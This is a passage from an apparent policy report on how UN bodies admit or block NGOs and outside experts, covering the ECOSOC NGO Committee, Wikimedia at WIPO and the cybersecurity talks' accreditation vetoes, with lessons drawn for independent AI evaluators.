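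McMahon (2013), in *The Universal Periodic Review*, identified 6,967 civil society recommendations in the summaries for reviews between December 2008 and May 2012, and compared 2,448 of them with states' recommendations. About 67% matched a state's recommendation at least in general terms, and 27% matched one closely. In one close match, Human Rights Watch proposed that Kazakhstan cap defamation awards and the Netherlands recommended limiting them. General matches could be very loose, as when Amnesty International wanted Bahrain to allow demonstrations for election purposes and Japan recommended that it guarantee freedom of expression, association and assembly.

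The 27% is the more relevant figure for evaluators, because a technical finding may lose its value if a diplomat turns it into a general principle. McMahon thinks states often made specific proposals more general, perhaps to avoid being too strict with countries that would later review them.

McMahon says these matches do not prove influence. States may have known about the same problems and made the same recommendations anyway, and the study does not estimate how often that would happen. The study could also miss some influence, since groups lobby embassies directly and states may reword proposals to avoid seeming to copy them.

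Evidence also conflicts on whether countries under review were more likely to accept recommendations that reflected civil society proposals. In McMahon's data, they accepted 80% of these recommendations, compared with 74% of all recommendations. An earlier study by Moss, which McMahon summarises, covered 16 countries reviewed in 2008. Those countries accepted 38% of the recommendations that matched civil society concerns, compared with 57% of the others.

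The UN human rights office summarises NGO submissions for states and leaves some proposals out. *IOs' selective adoption of NGO information* (Nie, 2023) examined how the office used submissions from more than 7,000 organisations and coalitions between 2008 and 2016. The office was more likely to use information that came from reputable organisations, was in neutral language and had the support of more groups. It also favoured organisations with general or special consultative status, while those on the Roster did no better than those with no status. General or special status may therefore help an organisation get its written evidence into the summary, although it may only reflect a good reputation. An evaluator would probably benefit from the preference for neutral language but might be at a disadvantage if it submitted alone.

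NGOs may also need to lobby for their submissions. In *Unpacking the Relationship between State and NGO Recommendations in the UPR Process*, a study of Kenya and Zambia, Etone and Vasilliades (2025) found that how closely states' recommendations matched those of NGOs depended on the NGOs' lobbying strategies and on whether they had a well-organised national coalition.

None of these studies settles whether access brings expertise into a treaty. In the Universal Periodic Review, each state writes its own recommendations without needing others' agreement, whereas treaty wording has to survive other states' objections. Research on negotiated texts is less precise. *What influence does civil society have on the "Agenda 2030"?* (Sénit, 2016) reports that the UN's Sustainable Development Goals drew on some ten million voices from civil society. Yet her later article, *Leaving no one behind?* (2020),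 argues that civil society forums had limited influence on the negotiations. *When Civil Society Plants the Seeds of Normative Change* (2025) uses documents and 11 interviews to follow peasant movements' demands into a 2018 UN declaration on peasants' rights. It covers a campaign that succeeded after nearly three decades, so it cannot show how often such efforts fail.

A better test would follow proposals from admitted and excluded organisations through successive drafts of a treaty. Researchers would need the drafts and a record of why states changed them, but closed drafting groups rarely provide either. Observers face a similar problem. IPS's *The Plastics Treaty Process Needs Greatly Improved Observer Participation* (2026), an opinion article about the current plastics negotiations, argues that observers should be able to see that states are genuinely considering their proposals.

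## Accreditation decisions on NGOs at the UN and its agencies

Accreditation decisions are fairly well documented, whereas governments seldom explain why they changed a treaty draft. The Committee on NGOs, whose 19 member states recommend organisations for consultative status with ECOSOC, does much of its work on camera and reports its totals. Observers from the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR) attend its sessions and count the questions states ask. ISHR campaigns for easier accreditation and has clashed with China, which tried to interrupt its speakers at the UN Human Rights Council in 2023 and 2024. Its counts are probably reliable, since its totals for the most recent session match the Committee's, but its judgements about why states ask their questions deserve more caution.

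### Refusal without a vote

Even a neutral-sounding question can hold up an application. When the Committee met in May 2026, the vice-chair proposed spending one minute on each new application and two on each deferred one, according to the automatically generated record on UN Transcripts (2026). Most new applications went through without questions. When a state asked one, the vice-chair said the Committee would pass it on, then called the next applicant. At another meeting recorded on UN Transcripts, China asked a forum of Arab foundations for its 2026 work plan.

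A state that asks an NGO for its work plan can ask again later, because the plan goes out of date every year. *China's efforts to block civil society access to the United Nations* (Viana David, 2025), a report for ISHR, lists 15 NGOs that had waited at least seven years for accreditation and shows what China asked them at nine sessions between 2020 and 2024. At seven of those sessions, China questioned a group working on self-determination for West Papuans in Indonesia. Two of the questions were about the group's sources of funding, and two were about its cooperation with governments.

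An applicant can lose in this way without any state voting against it. If the applicant stops answering the Committee, the Committee eventually closes the file, though the applicant may start again. The Committee closed 49 files in May 2026. Two of those organisations had applied nearly a decade earlier and had kept answering for more than eight years before giving up, according to ISHR's *UN NGO Committee resumed session* (2026). An NGO statement published by APC, a network of internet rights groups, calls arbitrary deferrals "de facto rejections".

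The Committee met twice in 2026, in January and May. The figures below come from ISHR's *NGO Committee revokes status for accredited groups through gravely concerning process* (2026), which covers the January session, and from ISHR's account of the May session.

| | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications considered | 618 | 463 |
| Recommended for status | 214 (34.6%) | 90 (19.4%) |
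| New applications recommended | 148 of 237 (62.4%) | 71 of 102 (69.6%) |
| Deferred applications recommended | 66 of 381 (17.3%) | 19 of 361 (5.2%) |
| Share of questions from China, India and Pakistan | Nearly 50% | Over 50% |

New applicants were slightly more successful in the second session. The overall rate fell because there were fewer new applicants, which UN staff attributed to their own workload, and because the Committee cleared so few deferred applications. ISHR calls the 5.2% a record low. If every deferred applicant had the same chance, one already waiting in January would have had roughly a one in five chance of a recommendation by June.

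Deferred applications can be expected to win recommendation less often than new ones, since the easy cases are decided first. But their success rate also seems to depend on which states are asking questions. In mid-2025 the United States caused nearly half of all deferrals and China almost a third, and the Committee recommended 7.3% of the deferred applicants, according to ISHR's *Crucial questions on civil society engagement still open at the end* (2025). In January 2026 the United States asked no questions, and the rate more than doubled before falling again in May. Two or three sessions are too few to prove the connection, but they do show that authoritarian governments are not the only ones that use deferral as a tactic.

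China is still the most persistent user of deferrals over a longer period. Between 2020 and 2024 the Committee deferred applications 2,977 times, counting repeat deferrals of the same applicant separately, and Viana David attributes 566 of these (19%) to China. China's share rose to 27% in 2024.

### The International Dalit Solidarity Network

The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which works on caste discrimination, waited about 15 years for accreditation, the longest delay on record. India repeatedly held up its application.

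The United States eventually forced the Committee to vote on the network and several other long-deferred applicants. Ten members voted against the network, five voted for it and two abstained. Viana David reports that members who oppose such motions often avoid the merits of the application and say they are defending the Committee's procedures and its habit of deciding by consensus. The United States then turned to ECOSOC, which admitted the network and eight other groups in December 2022.

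The Council did the same in July 2023, by 24 votes to 11 with 12 abstentions, for seven more organisations that had each waited at least six years. One was a centre that collects data on human rights in North Korea, which is about the closest any of these cases comes to involving a technical research body. China, India and Syria objected that the Council was interfering with the judgement of its own specialised committee.

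These 16 organisations had gained American backing by the time ECOSOC admitted them, and nothing in the record suggests that any of them had also become more competent. American backing is hard to rely on. In January 2026 the American delegation hardly took part in the Committee's work, and it was absent when the Committee voted to take status away from two organisations.

### Terminology and alliances

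Many of China's questions are unrelated to an applicant's work. China searches applicants' websites for references to Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macao or Tibet that depart from its preferred wording, and asks for corrections. Viana David counts 70 deferrals between 2020 and 2024 over Taiwan alone. A Pakistani anti-poverty institute was deferred after it had already been asked to write "Taiwan, Province of China" and had missed several mentions. The Colombian Association of Psychologists and a psychoanalytic association in Madrid were deferred over articles on their websites. China also asked the World Bicycle Industry Association about its relationship with the bicycle association in Taiwan.

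These cases matter for evaluators because they show that working on a technical subject gives an organisation little protection. Only about 15% of the organisations deferred in those years clearly worked on human rights, although Viana David thinks the true share is higher. An organisation that tests AI models would have trouble avoiding any mention of Taiwan, since so many of the chips that run them come from there.

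Other questions are harder to classify. The Better Cotton Initiative, which sets standards for cotton farming, stopped working in Xinjiang, China, in 2020 because of concerns about forced labour. Its application for accreditation has been on hold since May 2023, when China pointed to large amounts of government funding in its accounts and asked for a breakdown. Viana David discusses the case among questions that seem politically driven or overly inquisitive. China's question may have been political, but applicants must declare government support, and the question would be reasonable from a state with no interest in Xinjiang. An evaluator with a government grant could face the same question and could not show that the motive was political.

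Viana David also argues that states trade favours. China has delayed applications from groups that report on abuses in North Korea, Laos, Sri Lanka, Venezuela, Belarus and Syria, whose governments are on good terms with Beijing. Cuba deferred the application of Justice Centre, a Hong Kong human rights organisation, at three sessions. These cases suggest a bargain but do not prove one, because governments that share a dislike of outside criticism might ask the same questions without any agreement. China also questions so many applicants that many of them would be critics of friendly governments anyway, and the report does not compare how often it questions similar groups working on countries it is less close to.

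The World Uyghur Congress applied in 2019, but the Committee never considered its application. The UN staff who screen applications replied that the organisation appeared to promote an independent state on Chinese territory, contrary to the UN Charter. Reformers often propose giving UN staff a larger role in accreditation, as ISHR's Maithili Pai does in CIVICUS's *The NGO Committee must be reformed*. The Uyghur case suggests that staff would still have to make some political judgements, or would feel pressure to.

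### Government-organised NGOs

States can also fill meetings with government-organised NGOs, which present themselves as independent but are set up or directed by a state. Viana David reports that the number of Chinese government-organised NGOs at the Human Rights Council has grown rapidly since 2018, and names India, Pakistan, Cuba, Sri Lanka, Iran and Israel as other countries with such NGOs active there.

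Speaking time for NGOs at the Council is limited, so each statement by one of these groups can displace one from an independent organisation. Peter Irwin of the Uyghur Human Rights Project, whose application China has held up since 2022, told ISHR that these groups often repeat their government's position word for word. If so, they tell delegates nothing they could not hear from the state's diplomats. They can also make a disputed official claim appear to have independent support, which would be a more serious problem in a technical debate. A testing organisation secretly controlled by a government could vouch for that government's AI systems, and few delegates would be able to check its results.

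The Council cannot keep government-organised NGOs out once they have consultative status, as Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, then the UN's human rights chief, complained in 2015. The Committee can stop them before that, and some of its members try. The United States put 78 questions to applicants based in China between 2020 and 2024. Britain asked organisations with ties to Chinese ministries how they could remain non-governmental. Viana David is wary of formally defining government-organised NGOs, because a state could use the definition to exclude genuine NGOs.

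### Withdrawing status

An NGO can lose consultative status much faster than it can gain it. On 26 January 2026 Algeria complained about two accredited organisations. It said Il Cenacolo, based in Italy, was missing from the register of Italian NGOs and had made politically motivated statements at the Human Rights Council. It accused CIRAC, a Geneva group concerned with the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, of selling passes to UN premises and speaking on matters outside its expertise. Algeria asked for registration papers, board resolutions and accounts.

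Four days later Algeria called for a decision. CIRAC's reply had arrived that morning in French, and Switzerland, which hosts the group but has no vote on the Committee, asked for time to have it translated. Israel's motion to adjourn failed. The Committee voted 11 to 4, with one abstention, to recommend withdrawing Il Cenacolo's status and suspending CIRAC's for a year.

ECOSOC took up the recommendations on 10 June. UN Transcripts' *Economic and Social Council* (2026) records Switzerland protesting on behalf of 36 states, including itself. The Swiss delegate said that the Committee had not used these measures since 2021, that neither organisation had received the clear written reasons it was due, and that members had had only a few hours to read the replies. Yet no state objected when the president asked for objections, and the Council adopted both decisions without a vote. The 36 may have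 doubted that they could win, since some of them may not have had seats on the Council. Il Cenacolo must wait at least three years before reapplying.

Algeria defended the process at the same meeting. Its delegate said that four days was the standard period, that Committee members had seen evidence unavailable to Switzerland, and that none of the states that voted against had asked for clarification in the meantime. The last point is a fair criticism of those states. The claim that four days is standard is less convincing, because Algeria raised allegations against four other organisations at the same January session and the Committee was still sending them follow-up questions in May. In July the Council chose Algeria's ambassador as its president for the coming year, according to IISD's *ECOSOC Commences 2027 Cycle Under Algeria's Presidency* (2026).

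The possibility of losing status could matter to an evaluator even if it never loses it. An organisation that publishes an unwelcome finding about a state's AI systems would know that the state could ask the Committee to review the organisation's papers, leaving it less than a week to respond.

### The case for screening

Committee members deny that they are obstructing civil society and argue that somebody has to check whether applicants are what they claim to be. In May 2026 India complained of "tainted NGOs" that let unaccredited outsiders use their places at the UN. China said that NGOs should respect the sovereignty and territorial integrity of states. Twelve governments, part of a group that includes China, Cuba and Algeria, went further in a 2024 working paper. They described international NGOs as proxies for companies and foreign governments and complained that rich countries' organisations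 dominate. The Dominican Republic rejected that description on behalf of 58 states and the European Union.

Parts of this case are strong. Algeria compared one organisation's submitted lists with the speakers at the Human Rights Council and said several people had spoken for it without being registered. UN staff referred the complaints about this and three other organisations to a UN security unit in Geneva, whose inquiries were still open in May. One of the people concerned was already under review. Some questions to new applicants that month were also sensible. Britain asked a Hong Kong applicant how it could be a non-profit when the public register listed it as a private company limited by shares, and Pakistan asked another applicant for a working web address.

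Britain also asked a research institute in Beijing to explain its services, because all its income came from selling them. An evaluator funded by testing fees should expect the same question, which would be fair because companies that pay for tests may influence the results.

The pattern of deferrals is harder to explain as screening. The Committee could vote to refuse an applicant it had found to be a front, or recommend status for one whose answers were satisfactory, but hundreds of files stay open from one session to the next. Using the correct name for Taiwan does not show that an applicant is independent, and a government-organised NGO is the applicant least likely to get the name wrong. The groups that critics most often call fronts already speak at the Human Rights Council, so the Committee either let them through or failed to remove them.

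The Committee also has few ways to establish facts. It cannot examine a set of accounts in one or two minutes, and the head of the UN office that supports it told members in May that her staff could not see how an NGO authorises its speakers. In January 2026, for example, the Committee recommended the application of a Philippine organisation, the Transnational Anti-Organized Crime Intelligence Group, which it had deferred since January 2018. The Philippine government then said that the group's certificate of incorporation had been revoked, and the Committee put the application on hold again. If the government was right, the pause was justified, but the Committee had not settled whether the applicant legally existed during eight years of deferral.

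Israel voted against the two withdrawals. In closing remarks recorded by UN Transcripts (2026), its delegate also complained of an apparent bias against Jewish and Israeli organisations. States on different sides thus distrust the Committee's judgement but want to keep their own power to question applicants.

A working group set up in 2024 is meant to improve the procedure. India negotiated the removal of a provision for online participation. The Committee on NGOs will change membership in 2027, but not in ways that matter much for accreditation. Pakistan and Algeria will leave, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates will join, and China, India, Cuba, Britain and the United States will stay. CIVICUS Lens reports that only 20 states stood for the 19 seats.

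### Wikimedia at the World Intellectual Property Organization

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, applied in 2020 to become an observer at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN's specialised agency for copyright and patents. Few organisations have more practical experience of how copyright law affects the free sharing of information.

China objected to the Wikimedia Foundation's application to become an observer at WIPO. KEI's *China blocks Wikimedia Foundation's application to become an observer at WIPO* (2020) reports that China's delegation first said an unnamed organisation had not submitted its documents according to the rules. When WIPO's members discussed the application, China said that the Foundation had carried out political activities through its member organisations that could undermine China's sovereignty. It also wanted the Foundation to explain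 its positions on Taiwan, where volunteers run a local chapter. WIPO's members put off the decision. Communia (2020), an association that campaigns for the public domain, could recall only one earlier application that had failed.

In May 2022, six national Wikimedia chapters asked to attend WIPO's copyright committee. China opposed them too, arguing that they were subsidiaries of the Wikimedia Foundation. Creative Commons (2022), which publishes the licences that Wikipedia uses, reports that Russia, Iran, Venezuela, Bolivia and Nicaragua implicitly backed China. The committee turned down the requests, although the United States and several European countries said that the chapters met every criterion and had already contributed to debates on national copyright laws.

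The Foundation itself tried again in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Each time, WIPO's members failed to reach consensus because China objected, according to the Foundation's statement in RNA News' *Wikimedia Foundation's accreditation to World Intellectual Property Organization blocked* (2024). The 2024 refusal is the latest known decision. The agenda in UPOV's *Assemblies of the Member States of WIPO* (2026) shows that members were due to consider new observers in July 2026, but it is unclear whether the Foundation was among the candidates.

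None of the reported objections concerned copyright, and China did not dispute the Foundation's expertise or the reliability of its evidence. WIPO's negotiators therefore lost a knowledgeable observer for a reason unrelated to their work. They may still have heard its views through friendly governments or allied groups, and no study has examined whether its exclusion affected WIPO's texts.

The Foundation had more success elsewhere in the UN. It obtained consultative status with ECOSOC in 2022, according to its statement in RNA News' *Wikimedia Foundation blocked once again by China*, and spoke in the General Assembly hall in December 2025 during a review of internet governance (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). Its Taiwan chapter was publicly known on both occasions. ECOSOC can decide disputed applications by majority vote, while WIPO's practice of waiting for consensus let one state keep the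 Foundation out for years.

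## Accreditation decisions in the UN cybersecurity talks

States have kept dozens of organisations at a time out of the UN's cybersecurity talks, whereas at WIPO one state kept out a single organisation for years. The cybersecurity talks are the closest precedent for negotiations on advanced AI because they deal with international security and depend on knowledge held largely outside government. Security companies often detect attacks before governments know how serious they are, as Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) point out in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, the main account of the most recent exclusions. Hakmeh and Kaspar both belong to organisations that states blocked, so they have a stake, but diplomats have since given the same figures in public.

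The UN General Assembly first took up cybersecurity in 1998, according to *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026). Small groups of government experts met from 2004, and two working groups open to every member state followed. These groups' main product is eleven voluntary norms on how states should behave in cyberspace. In 2025 the second working group agreed to set up a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which began work in 2026. Its first chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

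### Refusals in the 2021–2025 working group

The second working group first met in December 2021, under Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, before states had agreed on which outsiders could attend. States agreed on the rules in April 2022, after two of the group's eleven sessions. Under these rules, any state could exclude an applicant that lacked consultative status, and did not have to say why.

States admitted 54 of the 86 applicants that needed their approval and refused the other 32, according to CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*. Another 17 organisations were admitted through consultative status. Most of the refusals came from Russia and Ukraine, which were at war with each other. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher whose think tank was among the 32, told SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, that Russia mainly objected to American and other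 Western organisations, while Ukraine mainly objected to those based in Russia or aligned with it.

The refusals excluded several kinds of expertise. States refused Microsoft, which makes software that many governments run and had opened an office at the UN in New York to take part in negotiations like these. They also refused the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of more than 150 technology companies that includes Microsoft, so the company couldn't take part through the coalition either. States also refused the Russian security company Kaspersky.

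The CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit in Geneva, tracks cyberattacks on vulnerable sectors and links incidents to the UN norms, according to Interface's *UN OEWG* (2025), a joint statement by outside organisations. Of the bodies refused accreditation, it probably came closest to what an AI evaluator might do under a treaty, because its independent data on harm could help show whether states were keeping their commitments.

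States also refused to accredit the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), whose members respond to attacks as they happen. The working group was discussing how to protect such teams from attack, and a protest letter from companies and trade groups argued that the teams' experience would be hard to do without. Paulus found this refusal especially worrying because FIRST had no obvious political leaning.

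Accredited organisations could speak during meetings and submit formal comments for the group's website. SC Media reported that those without accreditation could speak only afterwards, when many delegates had usually left. Paulus saw one possible benefit in having fewer Western organisations in the room, because those from Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia might be easier to hear if they could afford the trip to New York.

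### The majority vote that Canada and Chile proposed

In 2025 the working group had to write the access rules for its permanent successor. Gafoor's draft kept the single-state objection but required the future chair to hold informal talks with objecting states. Canada and Chile proposed that if those talks did not lead to consensus, states would settle the matter by majority vote as a last resort. By July a group of 41 states from several regions supported the proposal.

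If Russia had objected to accrediting Microsoft, for example, the chair would first have tried to change Russia's mind. If Russia had held firm, the other states could have outvoted it. A government would have had little reason to object unless it expected to persuade others, whereas under the existing rule objecting had almost no downside.

The joint statement published by Interface supported the proposal. It warned that informal talks alone would use up the chair's time and were "highly unlikely to result in any meaningful changes". It also called for objecting states to give specific reasons, and for final decisions at least six weeks before each session so that people could arrange travel and visas. If there was no vote, it asked that blocked applicants be allowed to attend without speaking while the talks went on. Gafoor had suggested this in January 2025 but later dropped it.

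The final rules contain neither the vote nor silent attendance. According to the text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the chair sends any information about an objection to all states and may hold informal talks for up to three months. States then exchange views at the next annual session if necessary. The chair can ask them to admit a blocked organisation only "if there is consensus to do so", so the objecting state must agree.

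The proposal probably failed because the working group took decisions by consensus, so a state that wanted to keep its veto over applicants could block any text that removed it. Iran's delegate later said that states had deleted another clause from an early draft in the same negotiations because it lacked consensus. That clause would have let the chair appoint the heads of smaller groups.

The supporters of a vote were also short of time. The working group's mandate ran out in July 2025, and the deadline pushed states to agree, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026). Canada and Chile would have had to risk the whole permanent body over one rule. If they had won, many blocked organisations might well have been admitted. Two months earlier, in the dispute over the youth policy meeting, the General Assembly had kept the final say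 by a wide margin, although states may be more cautious about security.

### The Global Mechanism's first year

Outside organisations had from 7 to 30 April 2026 to apply to the Global Mechanism. The secretariat sent every application to member states, which had until 20 May to object. Eight states objected, blocking 50 of the 92 applicants. Russia objected to 43.

States blocked either 54% or 71% of applicants, depending on which count of applicants is right, well above the 37% blocked in 2022. The higher percentage uses the EU delegate's count of 70 applicants, recorded in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatically generated transcript of the opening meeting in July. She may have left out NGOs with consultative status, as the 2022 total did. López's account of the procedure also implies that states could now object to these NGOs,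 which had only needed to notify the earlier group.

The blocked organisations include the EU Institute for Security Studies, which had run training and published research for the earlier talks, and a centre for cyber law at the University of Łódź in Poland. According to Britain, six of the organisations Russia blocked had been accredited to the working group. FIRST and the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, both refused in 2022, were admitted. Changes in competence seem unlikely to explain these reversals, since FIRST represented the same profession in both years.

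In most cases the objecting state gave no reason at the time. In July, Russia's delegate gave a general reason, saying that all the organisations Russia had refused either engaged in "unfounded political attribution of computer attacks" or spread propaganda against particular countries. Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, is ordinary work for security companies and researchers. By this standard, Russia could refuse a company for tracing an attack to a Russian agency, however good the company's evidence. An AI evaluator that found serious flaws in a state's systems could face the same objection.

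Russia based its test on the rule that outside organisations must not politicise the talks, and used it to judge what applicants had done elsewhere. In the published text, however, the rule covers how organisations behave once they are taking part, and makes the chair responsible for ensuring they follow it. Poland's delegate said the description did not fit the Łódź centre at all. Estonia's delegate replied that criticising a state is not propaganda, and that states are free to rebut criticism "but not to silence through accreditation vetoes".

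Estonia, acting on behalf of the EU, had also blocked Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and published its reasons. The company's parent group holds a licence administered by the FSB, Russia's security service, and is under EU sanctions, and the company itself has reportedly supported the FSB as a client. Russia and other states could at least examine and answer these reasons. But this objection also concerned the company's connections rather than its expertise, and an AI evaluator that works for a government's security agencies might face a similar objection from that government's rivals.

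López contacted all eight objecting states and invited them to speak to the organisations they had blocked. None changed its position, as the joint statement had predicted a year earlier. At the July session, Canada, Japan, Mexico, Kiribati and many others protested. Russia complained that states had blocked Russian NGOs without explanation, and reminded those states to use objections with caution. The United States said it had not objected to any organisation.

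The accredited organisations spoke on 22 July. According to the United Nations transcript, 14 had asked to speak and López gave them four minutes each, a total of less than an hour in a five-day session. FIRST described its 874 member teams in 118 countries, and an Italian company explained what it had learned from simulating attacks. Others spoke on behalf of young people or promoted their training courses. Giving the 50 blocked organisations four minutes each would have taken more than three extra hours. The chair would probably have had to shorten everyone's time, so accreditation alone would have given each organisation little chance to explain a technical problem.

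Accreditation lasts for the rest of a five-year cycle, so FIRST does not face new objections each year. Blocked organisations can apply again during the annual window, but the same state can object again.

### The case for leaving decisions to governments

The rules make negotiation and decision-making "exclusive prerogatives of Member States". Governments that want more outside experts accept this, and no state at the July session asked for outsiders to have a vote. These governments disagree with Russia and its allies about how much one government may control who advises the others.

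Russia insisted at the organisational session in March that the process be completely intergovernmental, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. In July its delegate said through an interpreter that "it is states that participate in the negotiation process and take relevant decisions" and that the role of everyone else "must be purely technical and advisory". Nicaragua said that organisations with political activities would find it difficult to contribute impartially. Iran argued that general UN practice could not override rules that states had negotiated for this body.

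China made the most developed case. Its delegate supported NGO participation in principle but said that NGOs had to follow the agreed procedure. He argued that the Mechanism's conclusions would matter only if every country could accept them, and that countries would have less confidence in conclusions from meetings with looser rules. He said governments that wanted to learn from NGOs could meet them in another room and take the lessons home. "No one will be stopping you from doing that," he said, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting. He also wanted states to choose the topics before the experts, so that experts would not set the agenda.

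Others share some of these governments' concerns. Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told SC Media that companies do not represent the will of citizens and should not be treated as countries. Mauritius welcomed outside expertise but asked for safeguards against conflicts of interest. That concern has some force for a company like Microsoft, whose products the norms may affect.

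The American delegate replied that outside organisations' expertise "is not a courtesy" and compared holding the talks without them to holding an agricultural convention without farmers. Chile's delegate pointed out that outsiders can inform a discussion while states still make all the decisions. Kiribati accepted that any state may object, but said the agreed procedure was meant "to open a conversation, not to quietly close a door".

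China's argument about acceptance deserves weight because the norms are voluntary and a state that distrusts the process can ignore them. But the argument supports having a common procedure, not making 43 unexplained objections under it, and the same rules ask states to object "judiciously". Sherman's point is a good reason to deny companies a vote, though nobody had proposed giving them one, and a weak reason to deny them four minutes to speak. Concerns about conflicts of interest would justify requiring applicants to disclose their funding and clients, which other delegations can't learn from an unexplained objection.

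### Other routes for blocked experts

The Mechanism's two thematic groups may be the best remaining route. One deals with threats to critical infrastructure and the other with helping states build their capabilities. They were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, and can send recommendations to the main session the following July. Hakmeh and Kaspar warn that such channels run alongside or after the formal negotiations, when positions have often hardened. But the December meeting comes seven months before the main session, so an expert heard there might have more influence than one who speaks briefly in July. This would fit Rietig's finding that academics mattered most early in the climate talks.

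States disagree about whether blocked experts can attend the thematic groups. Canada, Britain, Colombia and others say that accreditation applies only to formal meetings and that the groups are informal. They cite as a precedent an informal meeting the working group held in May 2024, where organisations could join the discussion with or without accreditation. Gafoor asked states to nominate experts for that meeting and chose some of them to give briefings. Russia, China, Iran and Cuba want the plenary's rules to apply to the groups too. China's delegate warned that the groups would otherwise become "nothing more than a workshop".

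The text favours Canada's reading but does not settle the matter. The accreditation rules mention only plenary sessions and review conferences. The first group's mandate, which López read out in a meeting recorded by UN Transcripts, provides for technical experts and other stakeholders to take part. Russia relies on a different paragraph, which it says admits only invited speakers. EU Cyber Direct points out that states never defined "informal". What states do in the first few years will probably become the starting point when they review the arrangements at the end of the five-year cycle.

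States have a similar dispute over invited speakers. They can nominate experts to a pool from which the groups' briefers may come. A government could therefore nominate someone from a blocked university, who would brief the other states on a specific question rather than make a general statement. Iran wants the pool to contain only people from accredited organisations, and Russia wants every state to approve each briefing. Under those conditions, a state that had blocked an organisation in May could also keep that organisation's experts from speaking in December. López wrote to states about the pool in September and again in November, when she also sent guiding questions, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

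Written papers are the hardest form of participation for other states to block. The rules allow outside organisations to submit papers for the Mechanism's website, and Hakmeh and Kaspar say that organisations do not need accreditation to do this. A paper also has room for a technical argument that would not fit into four minutes. However, delegates do not have to read it, and its author cannot correct misunderstandings during the debate.

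The chair must also consult outside organisations informally between sessions. According to a report by NAIIS, a Russian association that took part, more than 130 representatives of states, UN bodies and NGOs joined an online meeting on 17 July, three days before the main session (*Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced*, 2026). APC delivered a shortened version of its statement there (APC, 2026). Two states and two accredited NGOs gave the opening presentations, so accredited bodies seem to have had an advantage even at this informal meeting.

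Blocked organisations can sometimes meet diplomats in the same building. A project of the EU Institute for Security Studies advertised a lunchtime event at UN headquarters on 22 July, the day the accredited organisations gave their speeches. The event was to discuss how experts could make their contributions more useful to delegations, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Unlocking implementation state stakeholder networks in the UN Global Mechanism* (2026). Such events let experts talk for longer and answer questions, but only delegates who choose to attend will hear them.

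Finally, experts can join a government's delegation, and Hakmeh and Kaspar urge supportive governments to offer them places. A fellowship for women in cyber diplomacy already helps experts from developing countries join their national delegations. FIRST told the July session that its members had taken part in the UN's earlier expert groups as individuals since 2012, long before states refused to accredit the organisation itself. As at the climate talks, experts who join a delegation give up some of their independence.

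Because of these routes, the refusals probably did not cut negotiators off completely from any field of expertise, but how much expertise they lost is unknown. Dominioni and Persi Paoli analysed 3,210 statements by states in the working group and hundreds of written submissions, but covered outside contributions only in part and left a fuller study for later. EU Cyber Direct says outsiders had real influence in those years, but that it was invisible because it depended on personal relationships. It suggests that states record which expert advice they used.

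### Whether states with few experts lose most

Critics of the refusals often say that poorer and smaller states lose most. Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that rich governments can consult their own companies and pay for research, while others depend on international meetings to reach the same experts. Several delegates at the July session agreed. "We do not have deep benches of in-house expertise," Kiribati's delegate said, adding that the excluded organisations were often partners that small states relied on. The Philippines made a similar point about its own capabilities, and New Zealand, which is rich but small and remote, said outsiders helped even out the information available to states.

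These statements are good evidence that some small states value outside experts, but weaker evidence that the refusals deprived them of much. Kiribati mainly cited the help it had from technical partners in preparing its national cybersecurity strategy, its laws and an assessment of its capabilities. That work takes place outside the UN's main session and does not depend on accreditation. China's suggestion that governments consult NGOs elsewhere is therefore a partial answer, although a small foreign ministry may find it hard to identify and invite dozens of specialists who, if accredited, would all be in New York for the same week.

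States with limited resources were not united either. Cuba and Nicaragua defended the right to object, while the African Group asked for the floor but then postponed its statement. Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), a protest by more than 30 organisations and individuals, claims that the refusals fall disproportionately on organisations from developing countries, but gives no breakdown to support this. Its list of affected regions includes Europe and North America as well as Latin America and Asia, and leaves out Africa.

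Admitting more experts might not help the smallest delegations much unless those delegations can use the advice. EU Cyber Direct argues that many have no regular way of consulting experts at home and too few staff to follow two thematic groups at once. Some cannot follow a technical discussion without interpretation. EU Cyber Direct also expects most of the expertise on offer to come from well-funded organisations in Europe and North America, whose advice may not suit a country with very different networks and budgets.

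A better test would compare what small and large delegations say about technical subjects before and after the 2026 refusals. The statements Dominioni and Persi Paoli collected could provide the baseline. If small states' statements became less specific while large states' did not, the claim would look much stronger.

For now, small states may have more to lose than large ones, but the thematic groups probably matter more to them than the main session does. Experts in these groups could answer delegates' questions about practical problems, and the plan is to let people take part remotely. Kiribati's delegate called remote participation non-negotiable and asked that the groups draw on outside expertise. If Russia's reading of the rules prevails, Kiribati could join the December meetings from Tarawa, but the experts it wanted to question might not be allowed in.

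## Case histories of expert bodies and limits on industry

In the cybersecurity talks, a state could exclude an organisation without considering its expertise. Some treaties instead give outside experts a defined job and require an assessment of their fitness to do it. The treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer do this in different ways, and seismologists worked on the nuclear test ban for almost two decades before governments negotiated it. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, by contrast, restricts the tobacco industry's involvement because of its interests, regardless of its expertise.

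### Laboratories that test for chemical weapons

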